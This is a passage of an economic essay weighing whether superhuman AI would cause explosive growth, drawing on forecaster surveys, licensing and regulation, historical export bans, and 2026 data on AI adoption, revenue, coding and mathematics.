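In their 2023 debate, Clancy put the odds of explosive growth at 10–20% and Besiroglu put them at 65%, both assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks. Most of Clancy's 10–20% was for growth near the low end of the explosive range. Besiroglu suggested at the end that any estimate between 25% and 75% would be reasonable given the evidence.

Erdil and Besiroglu gave their roughly even odds in the same year, on the assumption that AI could automate nearly everything. They called odds below 20% "unreasonably low", which would rule out most of Clancy's range. They also report that Tom Davidson, who had studied the question in 2021, gave a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI was developed.

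Trammell told Epoch AI that growth ten times faster than today's was more likely than not within fifty years. His estimate doesn't assume that superhuman AI arrives, though he thinks fifty years is probably long enough to develop it.

Most economists expect much less. In a 2025 poll, *AI and Growth*, the Kent Clark Center asked leading American economists whether they agreed that AI would substantially raise growth in income per person over the next ten years. With answers weighted by confidence, 46% agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. European economists gave similar answers. The question didn't assume superhuman AI or define "substantially". Olivier Blanchard, who agreed, had in mind productivity growth rising by at least half a percentage point.

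*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a more useful survey for this purpose, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast US growth both with no assumption about AI and in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. AI had to be as cheap and reliable as people to meet that standard, but the scenario left open how widely firms would use it. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance on average. The superforecasters in the table are people with an unusually accurate forecasting record.

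| Group | Growth in 2045–49, no assumption about AI | Growth in 2045–49, rapid scenario | 10th to 90th percentile, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even the AI experts' 90th percentile is less than half the 20% threshold. But the table shows medians, which barely reflect the few people who expected far more. When Karger and colleagues combined everyone's forecasts into one distribution, they capped growth at 10%, so the result can't show how much probability people gave to 20% or 30%. The sample is also small and may be unrepresentative. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and their final sample included 69 economists and 52 AI experts.

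The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), describes the economists' reasons. Many expected AI to spread as slowly as electricity or personal computers did. Others pointed to chip shortages, the years it takes to build power plants, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. Some thought GDP might lag because many people would stop working. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it would arrive.

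The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is surprisingly low. The US economy would be only about 25% larger in 2050 than on the path they actually expect. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula with σ at 0.5, a gain of that size means people keep 89% of tasks. The path the economists expect already includes some benefit from AI, so a fairer baseline might be the 1.6% annual growth in one of the long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues cite. The economy would be about 55% larger than on that baseline, and people would keep about 80% of tasks. If the formula is even roughly right, the economists must expect either that firms will hand over only a tenth to a fifth of tasks in the two decades after AI surpasses people at most of them, or that wars, ageing and other setbacks will cancel out much of the gain.

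## Whether law, politics and sectors without competition would slow it

Law and weak competition may be part of the reason economists expect so little growth even if AI surpasses people by 2030. Competition pushes a firm to adopt AI only if its customers can leave and a better rival can legally serve them. A driver tired of queuing for a licence can't get one from a rival office with shorter queues, and a patient can't legally buy surgery from a start-up whose AI isn't licensed to perform it.

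### How much of the economy competition reaches only weakly

Official figures suggest that these sectors make up roughly a third of the US economy. Government produced 11.3% of GDP in mid-2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2025). The bureau puts private health care, education and social assistance at 8.7% in mid-2026. Property and rental businesses produced $4.3 trillion a year at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026), which is about 13.5% of GDP. The shares can be added together because they leave out what each sector buys from the others.

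| Sector | Share of US GDP | Where rivals can win work | Where they mostly can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, including public schools | 11.3% | Contracts that agencies put out to tender | Courts, policing, tax collection |
| Private health care, education and social assistance | 8.7% | Clinics and colleges in large cities | Towns with one hospital, and work that only licensed staff may do |
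| Property and rental, mostly housing | About 13.5% | Letting, selling and managing homes | New homes where planners refuse permission |

Licensed professions add to this total, but some of their workers are already counted in it. In 2025, 21.6% of employed Americans, about 35 million people, held a licence to do some kind of work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. Many of them were nurses and teachers. Licence holders outside health and education occupations made up about 13% of all workers. If they produced 13% of GDP, and none of them worked in government or property, the total would rise to about 47%. But some are police officers and estate agents, who are already counted under government and property, and some hold a licence their job doesn't require, so the real figure is probably between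 a third and just under a half.

Competition still operates in much of health care. US health spending was 18.0% of GDP in 2024, including drugs and equipment from other industries. The federal government financed 31% of it, households 28%, private businesses 18%, and state and local governments 16%, according to the California Health Care Foundation's *National Health Spending Almanac* (2026). A well-insured patient has little reason to look for a cheaper doctor, but insurers, employers and governments do. If they sent patients to clinics that used AI, they could change the market faster than millions of patients choosing separately.

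Housing is harder to change. Housing services made up 12.3% of GDP at the end of 2025, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Housing’s Share of GDP Declined Further at the End of 2025* (2026). This share includes the rent statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves, which no rival can undercut. AI and robots could make homes cheaper by building more of them, but home building and renovation came to only 3.7% of GDP. Even a much faster building industry would need years to add much to the existing stock.

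Licensing varies widely between occupations. About 60% of people in legal occupations held a licence, compared with 17% in business and financial operations, which include accountancy, and 6% in computing. A software firm could therefore replace most of its staff without a licensing board's approval, but rules on who may practise would soon restrict a law firm that tried to do the same.

Even if law kept AI out of these sectors, the economy could grow very fast. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, shutting AI out of a third of all tasks would still let output rise ninefold, or about 25% a year over ten years. That assumes AI can do everything else, including physical work, and that the people it replaces move into the protected sectors. But a rule that keeps AI out of nursing may also keep out a former accountant who has no nursing licence. If nobody could move, output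 would only triple, or grow less than 12% a year. Growth could therefore depend as much on how easily people can enter the protected sectors as on how large those sectors are.

### How rules slow adoption

In the debate with Besiroglu, Clancy lists some rules AI would face. American carmakers usually have to sell through dealers. Builders need planning permission and environmental reviews, and plumbers, cosmetologists and doctors need licences. He expects governments to update such rules for a world with superhuman AI, but only through slow and messy democratic politics.

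Licensing rules could let AI do the work as long as a qualified person supervises it. Their effect would depend on what counts as supervision. A radiologist who can read 50 scans a day could still handle only 50 if the law required rereading every scan the AI had read, but could supervise 5,000 if it required checking one in a hundred.

Liability could speed adoption up or slow it down. If a serious mistake in a company's accounts costs $100,000 in damages, a human firm that makes one in every 500 jobs would pay an average of $200 per job. An AI that made one in every 5,000 would cost $20 per job in damages, so ordinary liability would favour the AI. But if courts awarded twenty times as much when a machine was at fault, the AI would cost $400 per job. Insurers might also charge high premiums simply because they didn't yet know how often the AI failed.

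Planning rules would mostly affect physical work and the data centres and power stations that AI needs. If a planning system delayed every factory and power station by just over three years, that alone would cut Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% growth to 19%.

### What happened when a drug regulator hurried

Companies have to test a new drug on people before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will let them sell it. The Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech is a good test of how much a regulator will speed up when the benefits are enormous. The companies began their main trial, with more than 40,000 volunteers, on 27 July 2020. They applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November, and the FDA granted it on 11 December. The FDA gave full approval in August 2021.

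The FDA's emergency review of a Covid vaccine took three weeks instead of the usual six to ten months, but the FDA still required a trial. Nearly four of the four and a half months between the start of the trial and authorisation went on giving volunteers two doses, watching for side effects and waiting for enough people to catch Covid. An AI that reviewed the application instantly would have saved three weeks.

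The trial was also quick because the virus was spreading fast. A drug for a slow-developing disease might need six years of trials and ten months of review, and abolishing the review would save only about an eighth of the total. Regulators could accept less evidence, or evidence from simulations, but they would have to decide how much risk to take with patients. The vaccine case supports Besiroglu's view that a large enough benefit can loosen rules, but it also shows that part of the delay would remain.

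### Rules on building AI and rules on using it

Erdil and Besiroglu discuss three ways governments could hold AI back. Governments could restrict large training runs or use copyright law to keep developers from training on certain data, both of which would limit who can build AI. They could also ban AI from certain kinds of work, which would limit what people may do with AI that already exists.

Rules on building AI could work for a while, because the largest training runs need so much computing power that they are hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates of how quickly efficiency doubled in image recognition, one of 9 months and the other of 16. In the debate, Besiroglu says the cost of training a given model falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost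 about $10,000 in ten years, and governments would have to watch an enormous number of people to enforce a ban.

Cheap training doesn't undermine rules on use in the same way. Someone who trained an excellent AI doctor at home still couldn't use it to prescribe drugs or bill an insurer. A business that serves the public has to advertise, sign contracts and pay tax, so regulators can find it. Regulators would struggle to stop employees from quietly asking a chatbot for help, but an accountancy firm could hardly replace ninety of its hundred staff in secret.

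The question assumes that superhuman AI already exists, so rules on using it matter more than rules on building it. Rules on building it would matter mainly if they held back further improvements or the supply of chips.

### Whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or nuclear power

Strict regulation has probably held back nuclear power in many countries, but Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI's economic and military value to make limits on it as imperfect as nuclear arms control. They conclude that regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, though they think it could, especially if a visible AI disaster frightened people into acting.

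Eight decades after the first nuclear weapon, only nine countries have any. If superhuman AI spread that slowly, most countries would go without it for decades. But AI could spread faster, because a country could copy the software or rent it from abroad, while nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities.

A government could also use AI in its army but keep it out of its courts. The military argument is a strong reason for states to build AI and use it for defence, but not a direct reason to allow it in civilian work such as signing tax returns. Nuclear power may be the better comparison for much of the economy. Besiroglu himself lists nuclear energy, human genetic modification and gene drives as technologies that regulation has arguably slowed.

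Rivalry between countries could still put pressure on civilian rules, because a larger economy can pay for a larger army. If two countries started with economies of the same size, and one grew by 20% a year while the other grew by 3%, the first economy would be 4.6 times as large as the second after ten years. The slower-growing country's government would then find it hard to defend its licensing rules.

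A single permissive country could be enough for explosive growth in world output, through market selection between countries. If a country that produces a tenth of world output grew by 40% a year while everywhere else grew by 3%, world growth would at first be less than 7%. It would reach 30% after about ten years, because the fast-growing country would by then produce almost three quarters of world output. This example assumes that the country doesn't run short of land, energy or imported materials, which a small country might.

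### Britain's ban on exporting machines and skilled workers

Erdil and Besiroglu's main historical example is Britain's attempt to keep Industrial Revolution technology to itself. According to Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973), Parliament passed ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machinery or recruiting skilled workers to go abroad. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843.

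People constantly evaded the laws. Macmillan's *Agents of Industrialization* describes how William Cockerill, a carpenter from Lancashire, and his sons began building cotton-spinning equipment in Belgium in 1799. An MP told Parliament in 1841 that one exporter had shipped 500 banned blades for finishing woollen cloth by labelling them "chaff cutters" (Hansard, *Exportation of Machinery*). According to machine-makers, smugglers charged an average of 25% to get the machinery for a whole cotton mill out of the country, but the machine-makers wanted the ban lifted, so they had reason to make it look futile.

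William Gladstone, who later became prime minister, moved the repeal of the ban on exporting machinery in August 1843. According to Hansard, Parliament's official record of debates, he called the ban "nugatory". Customs officers could seize only parts of a machine, which were worthless on their own, so the owners often bought them back for next to nothing and exported them again. Meanwhile, Belgian manufacturers had built up an export trade worth £236,000 in 1838. Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977), which used government records, also found that the policy became impossible to enforce.

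The ban may have achieved more in its early years. Gladstone said that foreign manufacturers once had to pay 50% more than British ones for their machines, and that for some time experience had seemed to confirm Britain's monopoly. Machines were of little use without people who understood them. When someone smuggled a spinning mule, then the most advanced spinning machine, to Philadelphia in 1783, a local mechanic couldn't put it together. Superhuman AI could explain how to set itself up, so an export ban on AI software might fail sooner. A ban on chips would be easier to enforce because chips have to be physically shipped.

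It is also a poor test of whether a government can restrain use at home, because Britain wanted its own mills, and only them, to use the machines. A closer example is the Calico Acts, which kept British firms from selling all-cotton cloth in Britain until Parliament repealed them in 1774. Pseudoerasmus (2017) argues in *The Calico Acts* that the laws may have delayed textile mechanisation by decades, but calls this plausible rather than demonstrated.

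Gladstone explained that restrictions at home are easier to enforce because officials could seize a smuggled import anywhere in the country, but couldn't touch a machine once it had left Britain. A law against AI doctors would be easier to enforce for the same reason, since officials could find a clinic the same way its patients do. Erdil and Besiroglu's example is therefore good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology from its rivals forever, but weak evidence on whether it can keep that technology out of its own hospitals.

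### Whether the gains would come in time to change the rules

Besiroglu accepts that law may keep AI out of medicine, legal practice and many other services. But he argues that AI could raise output by many orders of magnitude, which would give people strong financial reasons to remove the rules or get around them. He also warns that if human labour lost most of its value, workers would lose much of their political influence, and the owners of AI could use it to suppress protests and shape the rules.

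Clancy objects that this argument assumes AI is very powerful and then theorizes about how that power would affect politics. If missing data, slow experiments or other bottlenecks made AI less useful than Besiroglu expects, it would generate much less of the money that is supposed to get the rules changed.

The assumption that AI is superhuman only partly answers this objection. An AI can be better than every doctor and still save patients very little money if the law requires a doctor to repeat all its work. Voters who saw such small savings might reasonably wonder why they should change the law. But the professionals who would lose their income would know exactly how much they stood to lose, and licence holders alone make up more than a fifth of American workers.

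Pressure to change such rules could build in at least two ways. Sectors without them, such as software, could become so much cheaper that people noticed the difference. Or one state or country could change its rules first and let everyone else see the results. If patients in one state could get a reliable diagnosis for $5, politicians in the next state would struggle to defend a price of $300. Either way, the change would probably take years of elections and court cases, even if the AI was already capable of the work.

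### American opinion and policy in 2026

Most Americans already want AI to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. Quinnipiac got 77% when it asked whether companies should stop or slow down until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems. CBS News left out that condition in a poll the same month and got 55%. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but in three of the four polls that gave results by party, a majority of Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast.

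Only one of the five polls, by Fox News in January, asked about the use of AI, and 59% said it was moving too quickly. The other four asked about AI's development or progress, so they are weak evidence that voters would support keeping it out of accountancy or medicine, where many people might welcome lower prices. Opposition to its use could grow quickly if many people lost their jobs.

The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown. In September, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he also said the country could add guardrails. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, a summary of a panel discussion that month, says competition with China and between developers makes a simple pause increasingly hard to imagine. So far, rivalry between states has outweighed public opinion, as Erdil and Besiroglu would expect.

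The best-known American proposals of 2026 also concern building AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause, but he called for a slower pace in September and set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess the models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training runs. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

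Such a wait could slow the improvement of AI considerably. If a developer produced a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait each time would stretch the interval to nine months. But it would barely delay an accountancy firm renting a model already on sale. A few months would hardly matter over the ten or twenty years that AI might take to spread through the economy, unless they held up an improvement that firms were waiting for.

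The president has refused to slow AI companies down, but American state and local governments could still limit how fast other firms use their products. States license most doctors, lawyers and accountants, state courts decide many liability cases, and local governments control most planning. Even with the federal government's full support, an accountancy firm could still need approval from fifty state boards before its AI could sign companies' accounts in every state.

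## What AI adoption up to late 2026 shows

No AI that firms could rent in late 2026 was superhuman at most work. The best models had solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, but Patel still couldn't use one as his video editor. Current data are therefore only a partial test of the premise. They cover how quickly firms adopt AI that does some of their work well and which human steps then slow them down, but not what an accountancy firm would do if AI could replace ninety of its hundred staff, because no firm has had that choice.

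### How many firms and workers use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*) to 25.0% in the latest results, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article about a December Goldman Sachs report.

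Part of that rise comes from a change in the question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then began asking about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. An accountancy firm that used AI only to write its advertisements could have answered "no" one month and "yes" the next. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the survey has called AI "Super Intelligence", a term that here includes ordinary chatbots (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

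The share of businesses using AI grew from 18% to 25% in about eleven months, which is fairly quick by historical standards. If adoption followed Griliches's logistic curve at this rate and every business eventually used AI, the spread from 10% to 90% would take about ten years. The same calculation gives about eight years when based on the last year of the old question, when the share rose from just under 6% to just under 10%. Hybrid corn took 4–12 years, and most innovations take 15–30. The latest share is also 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier.

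Other surveys give much higher figures, mainly because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of workers had an employer that used AI in some way. These figures are compatible because 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees but together employ only 27% of workers. If a town had nine two-person shops and an insurer with 200 employees, and only the insurer used AI, a tenth of firms would use AI but 92% of workers would have an employer that did.

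The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses that pay for AI at more than half. That figure is based on payments data from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers are not a random sample of American businesses. The Census figure is a better guide to how many firms use AI, and the surveys of workers are better for estimating AI's effect on national output.

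AI use is highest in industries where people work mostly at desks, as one would expect of AI delivered over the internet. In May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retailing. By December, more than 60% of computing and publishing firms used it. Larger firms were also more likely to use AI. In October, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees did, compared with 21–23% of firms with fewer than 20.

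### How much of the work AI does

These surveys count a firm as an adopter even if it only uses AI to draft one email. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a more detailed Census survey from the winter of 2025–26 to examine how adopters used AI. It found that 57% of them used AI in no more than three business functions, such as marketing or IT. Two thirds used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% had cut jobs.

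Surveys of workers track both the breadth and depth of AI use over time. The first three rows of the table show how many people use AI, and the last two show how much of everyone's working time it affects.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | – | 45% | 53% |
| Employees who use AI at work every day | – | 10% | 16% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 35.2% | 39.2% |
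| Share of all work hours in which generative AI helped | 4.1% | – | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours that generative AI saved | 1.6% | – | 2.2% |

The first two rows come from August polls by Gallup. Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* report the results. The other rows come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which economists run every quarter. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the survey's results for the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and Allen gives the 2025 figure.

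Daily use rose rapidly, by 60% in a year, but the time saved is still small. If workers turned every saved hour into extra output, saving 2.2% of work hours would raise output once, by about 2.2%. The increase in time saved since 2024 would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, while US income per person has long grown by about 2% a year. That contribution would be hard to detect in official productivity figures, which often move by more for other reasons. By comparison, an accountancy firm in which ten people did the work of a hundred would save 90% of its hours.

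Dividing the time saved by the number of users shows that the average weekly user saved about 5.7% of their hours in 2024 and about 5.6% in 2026, or just over two hours in a 40-hour week. Nearly all the growth in time saved came from more people using AI, even though models improved enormously between those dates. Newer users may save less than those who started early, which would hide a gain among experienced users. The figures also depend on users' own estimates of the time they saved.

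The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread and shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. Gallup found that about 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done.

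The depth of AI use varies by industry even more than its breadth. According to Gallup, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily in August 2026, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, which includes accountants. In the seven other industries, the share ranged from 8% to 17%.

### What firms have gained so far

The best-known evidence on profits is McKinsey's annual survey. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked 1,719 people in May and June what AI had done for their organisations. Only 37% credited it with any effect on earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as in 2025. Yet 44% said their organisation was scaling AI across the business, up from 38%, and 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

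That gap fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that individuals change faster than organisations. But profit is a poor measure of AI's economic benefit, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to clients.

Executives have noticed little effect on productivity either. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three, or less than half a percentage point a year. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week, so some may have known little about what it could do.

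The effect on jobs is also hard to see in most of the economy. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of businesses in the Census survey of winter 2025–26 said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. The rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That count leaves out jobs that firms didn't fill. In June, Goldman's broader estimate was a loss of 11,000 jobs a month, or less than 0.1% of American employment a year. Goldman found the losses mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

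Weak results in the early years of AI adoption could still be followed by stronger ones. When an accountancy firm adopts AI, its staff may spend months tidying records, rewriting procedures and checking the AI's work. Statisticians count those hours as an input but don't count the better procedures as output, so measured productivity falls. It rises once the staff return to serving clients with the new system. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve.

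McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found such a curve in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using Census data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Businesses that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first. They also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests they were changing their production process. Older businesses suffered most of the losses. About a third of the losses at older plants came from abandoning structured ways of managing production. Manufacturers that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

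The last finding applies only to firms that survived, so it may overstate what a typical adopter can expect. The AI of those years was also much narrower than a modern language model, and factories have more to rebuild than offices. Still, the study gives a reason to expect young firms to gain sooner, and the early adopters had at least four years to benefit, longer than most firms have had with language models. The J-curve is a limited defence of AI because, for several years, a technology that will eventually benefit firms can look the same as one that won't.

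### What AI companies earn and what they spend

Sales of AI have grown far faster than any measured benefit from using it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combmines the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI developers. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Companies that already earn billions almost never grow that fast.

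Later reports put Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined run-rate revenue at about $150 billion. Anthropic's was $81 billion as of October 31, according to a regulatory filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was close to $70 billion in late September, and its sales to businesses had more than doubled since July, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. A month earlier, You and Bye had put OpenAI's run-rate revenue at just over $40 billion, so the two estimates may not measure quite the same thing.

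Even $150 billion is less than half a percent of US GDP, and many of the customers are abroad. Patel thinks companies would willingly spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that could do knowledge workers' jobs. At the present scale, they are buying useful tools but nothing close to a replacement workforce. If revenue kept tripling every year, though, it would pass $1 trillion in less than two years. And if the price of a given amount of AI work is falling, use is growing faster than revenue.

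These sales suggest that companies are not slow to buy AI, though they may still be slow to change how they work after buying it. Cost has also begun to hold some of them back. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, including charges for each use of a model, had limited their organisation's use of AI.

Lichtenberg reports that companies around the world will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related equipment and buildings in 2026. In the United States, annual investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022. Lichtenberg concludes that AI looks "more like a capital expenditure boom than a productivity revolution".

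The boom affects GDP before AI has made anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as output. But imported chips don't add to American GDP, because statisticians subtract imports. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, AI workers earn the money that pays for more AI workers. The current boom doesn't yet work this way. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic spent all their revenue on hardware, they would cover only about 15% of this year's worldwide investment. Most of the money has to come from other businesses, lenders and investors who expect AI to earn much more later.

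### What happened when programmers wrote code faster

Software is the best place to look for larger gains, because AI is good at programming and programmers can adopt it without waiting for robots or a licence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

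This is good evidence that a determined employer can get much more out of AI than the average firm does. If the average weekly user of AI saves only about two hours a week, that may be partly because no manager has asked for more. But an output target encourages people to meet it in the easiest way. A developer, for example, can split one large change into two small ones. The share of changes that are reversed would reveal serious mistakes, but not correct work that was hardly worth doing.

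According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Most of the gain in coding did not result in customers getting more software they wanted.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing to publish it take the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, each release takes 23% less time, so a team can publish 30% more releases. Even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56%. Coding and the other tasks are complementary, so the bottleneck argument applies within a single team.

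AI that was superhuman at most work would also do the testing and much of the planning, which would remove some of this limit, but it couldn't make people want more software. The downloads are therefore the more worrying result for anyone who expects fast growth, though they leave out the great deal of software that companies write for themselves. McKinsey found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI. A count of public releases might miss what they built instead.

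### What happened in mathematics after AI passed the experts

Mathematics and theoretical computer science come closest to showing what happens when AI does a job better than the experts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. It finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The annual rate was sixteen times that of the best earlier year and about seventy times the earlier average.

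People who expect explosive growth have this sort of acceleration in mind, and it didn't require most mathematicians to change how they worked. A small number of AI developers and researchers with access to the strongest models could solve the problems for everyone, which supports the AI Futures Project's claim about aggressive users. Such users face unusually few obstacles in mathematics, because a solution needs no customers, factories or licences, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language.

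Part of the surge must also be temporary, which growth economists would call a level effect. Mathematicians had accumulated famous problems over decades, and AI resolved almost a third of the top 100 in half a year. At that rate the list would run out in little more than another year. Mathematicians and AI will pose new problems, but problems take time to become famous, so a count like djbinder's would probably fall even if AI kept improving.

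People still have to read the results and decide which ones matter, and this work has not sped up nearly as much. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers in mathematics, computer science and physics post their papers, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv announced a limit of two papers a month per submitter from 1 October, which it called a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

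STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faced the same pressure. Its two previous editions each drew about 800 submissions, but its public list for 2027 had 1,665 by November. The programme committee wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers may use AI.

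Better AI won't automatically remove this bottleneck, because some steps, such as the video requirement and the accountancy partner's review, do more than catch errors. Software can confirm that a proof is correct, but the committee also wants someone to understand it. Organisers could drop the video requirement if they came to care only about correct results. A business under pressure from rivals would have a stronger reason than a conference to drop such a step, unless its customers valued what the step achieved.

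The evidence from mathematics so far supports both camps, on different points. Discovery sped up far more than tenfold within months, while the field's institutions responded with quotas. This is weak evidence about GDP, because solving a famous problem adds almost nothing to measured output until somebody uses the solution.

### Missing capability or ordinary delay

In December 2025, Patel took slow adoption as a sign that AI lacked abilities that employees have, especially the ability to learn on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect adoption to be slow even if the AI were capable.

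Both explanations fit a year in which people use AI only a little, but they predict different things:

| | If AI lacks important abilities | If organisations are slow |
|---|---|---|
| Models gain the missing abilities | Use deepens quickly in most firms | Use deepens gradually, and much faster in some firms than in others |
| Models stop improving | Gains soon level off | Gains keep growing for years as firms reorganise |
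| New firms with no old procedures | They still need nearly as many people as other firms | They need far fewer people |
| Firms that don't use AI | They say it can't do their work | They see a use for it but haven't made the changes |

The evidence on new firms favours Patel. The AI-based start-ups in INSEAD's working paper were only 25% smaller than comparable ones. They had few old habits to overcome, so they could have been much smaller if the AI had been able to do most of the work. However, their founders used earlier models, and a start-up founded in late 2026 might look different.

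The North Carolina Department of Commerce found that most businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months said the technology did not apply to their operations. Few gave cost as the main obstacle. A bricklayer who says AI doesn't apply is probably right, but the answer is weaker evidence about desk work, since an accountant who gives it may not have tried a recent model.

The growth in sales also fits Patel's view. Businesses more than doubled their spending with OpenAI within a few months and adopted AI faster than they had planned. Firms that can move that fast probably wouldn't ignore a product that could do most of their staff's work at a fraction of the cost. However, some of the growth may come from a few heavy users, such as software companies, and the rest of the economy could still be slow to adopt AI.

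Other results support ordinary delay as an explanation. Firms can rent much the same models, but only about 6% of McKinsey's respondents were what it calls high performers, which attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI and describe its impact as significant. These organisations were more likely to have redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing procedures. Gallup found that employees were 1.7 times as likely to use AI frequently if they strongly agreed that their manager supported it. In both cases, causation could partly run the other way, since managers have more reason to support AI where it is already useful. Reverse causation is a less convincing explanation for the company that ordered its developers to double their output, because other employers had access to the same tools but asked for less.

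Both sides of the dispute could explain why the saving stayed at about two hours a week per user. Patel could say that models had become better at solving hard problems but not at learning a job, while Narayanan and Kapoor could say that workers had better tools but the same jobs. The steady saving is evidence against the simpler view that every improvement on a test of AI soon makes workers more productive.

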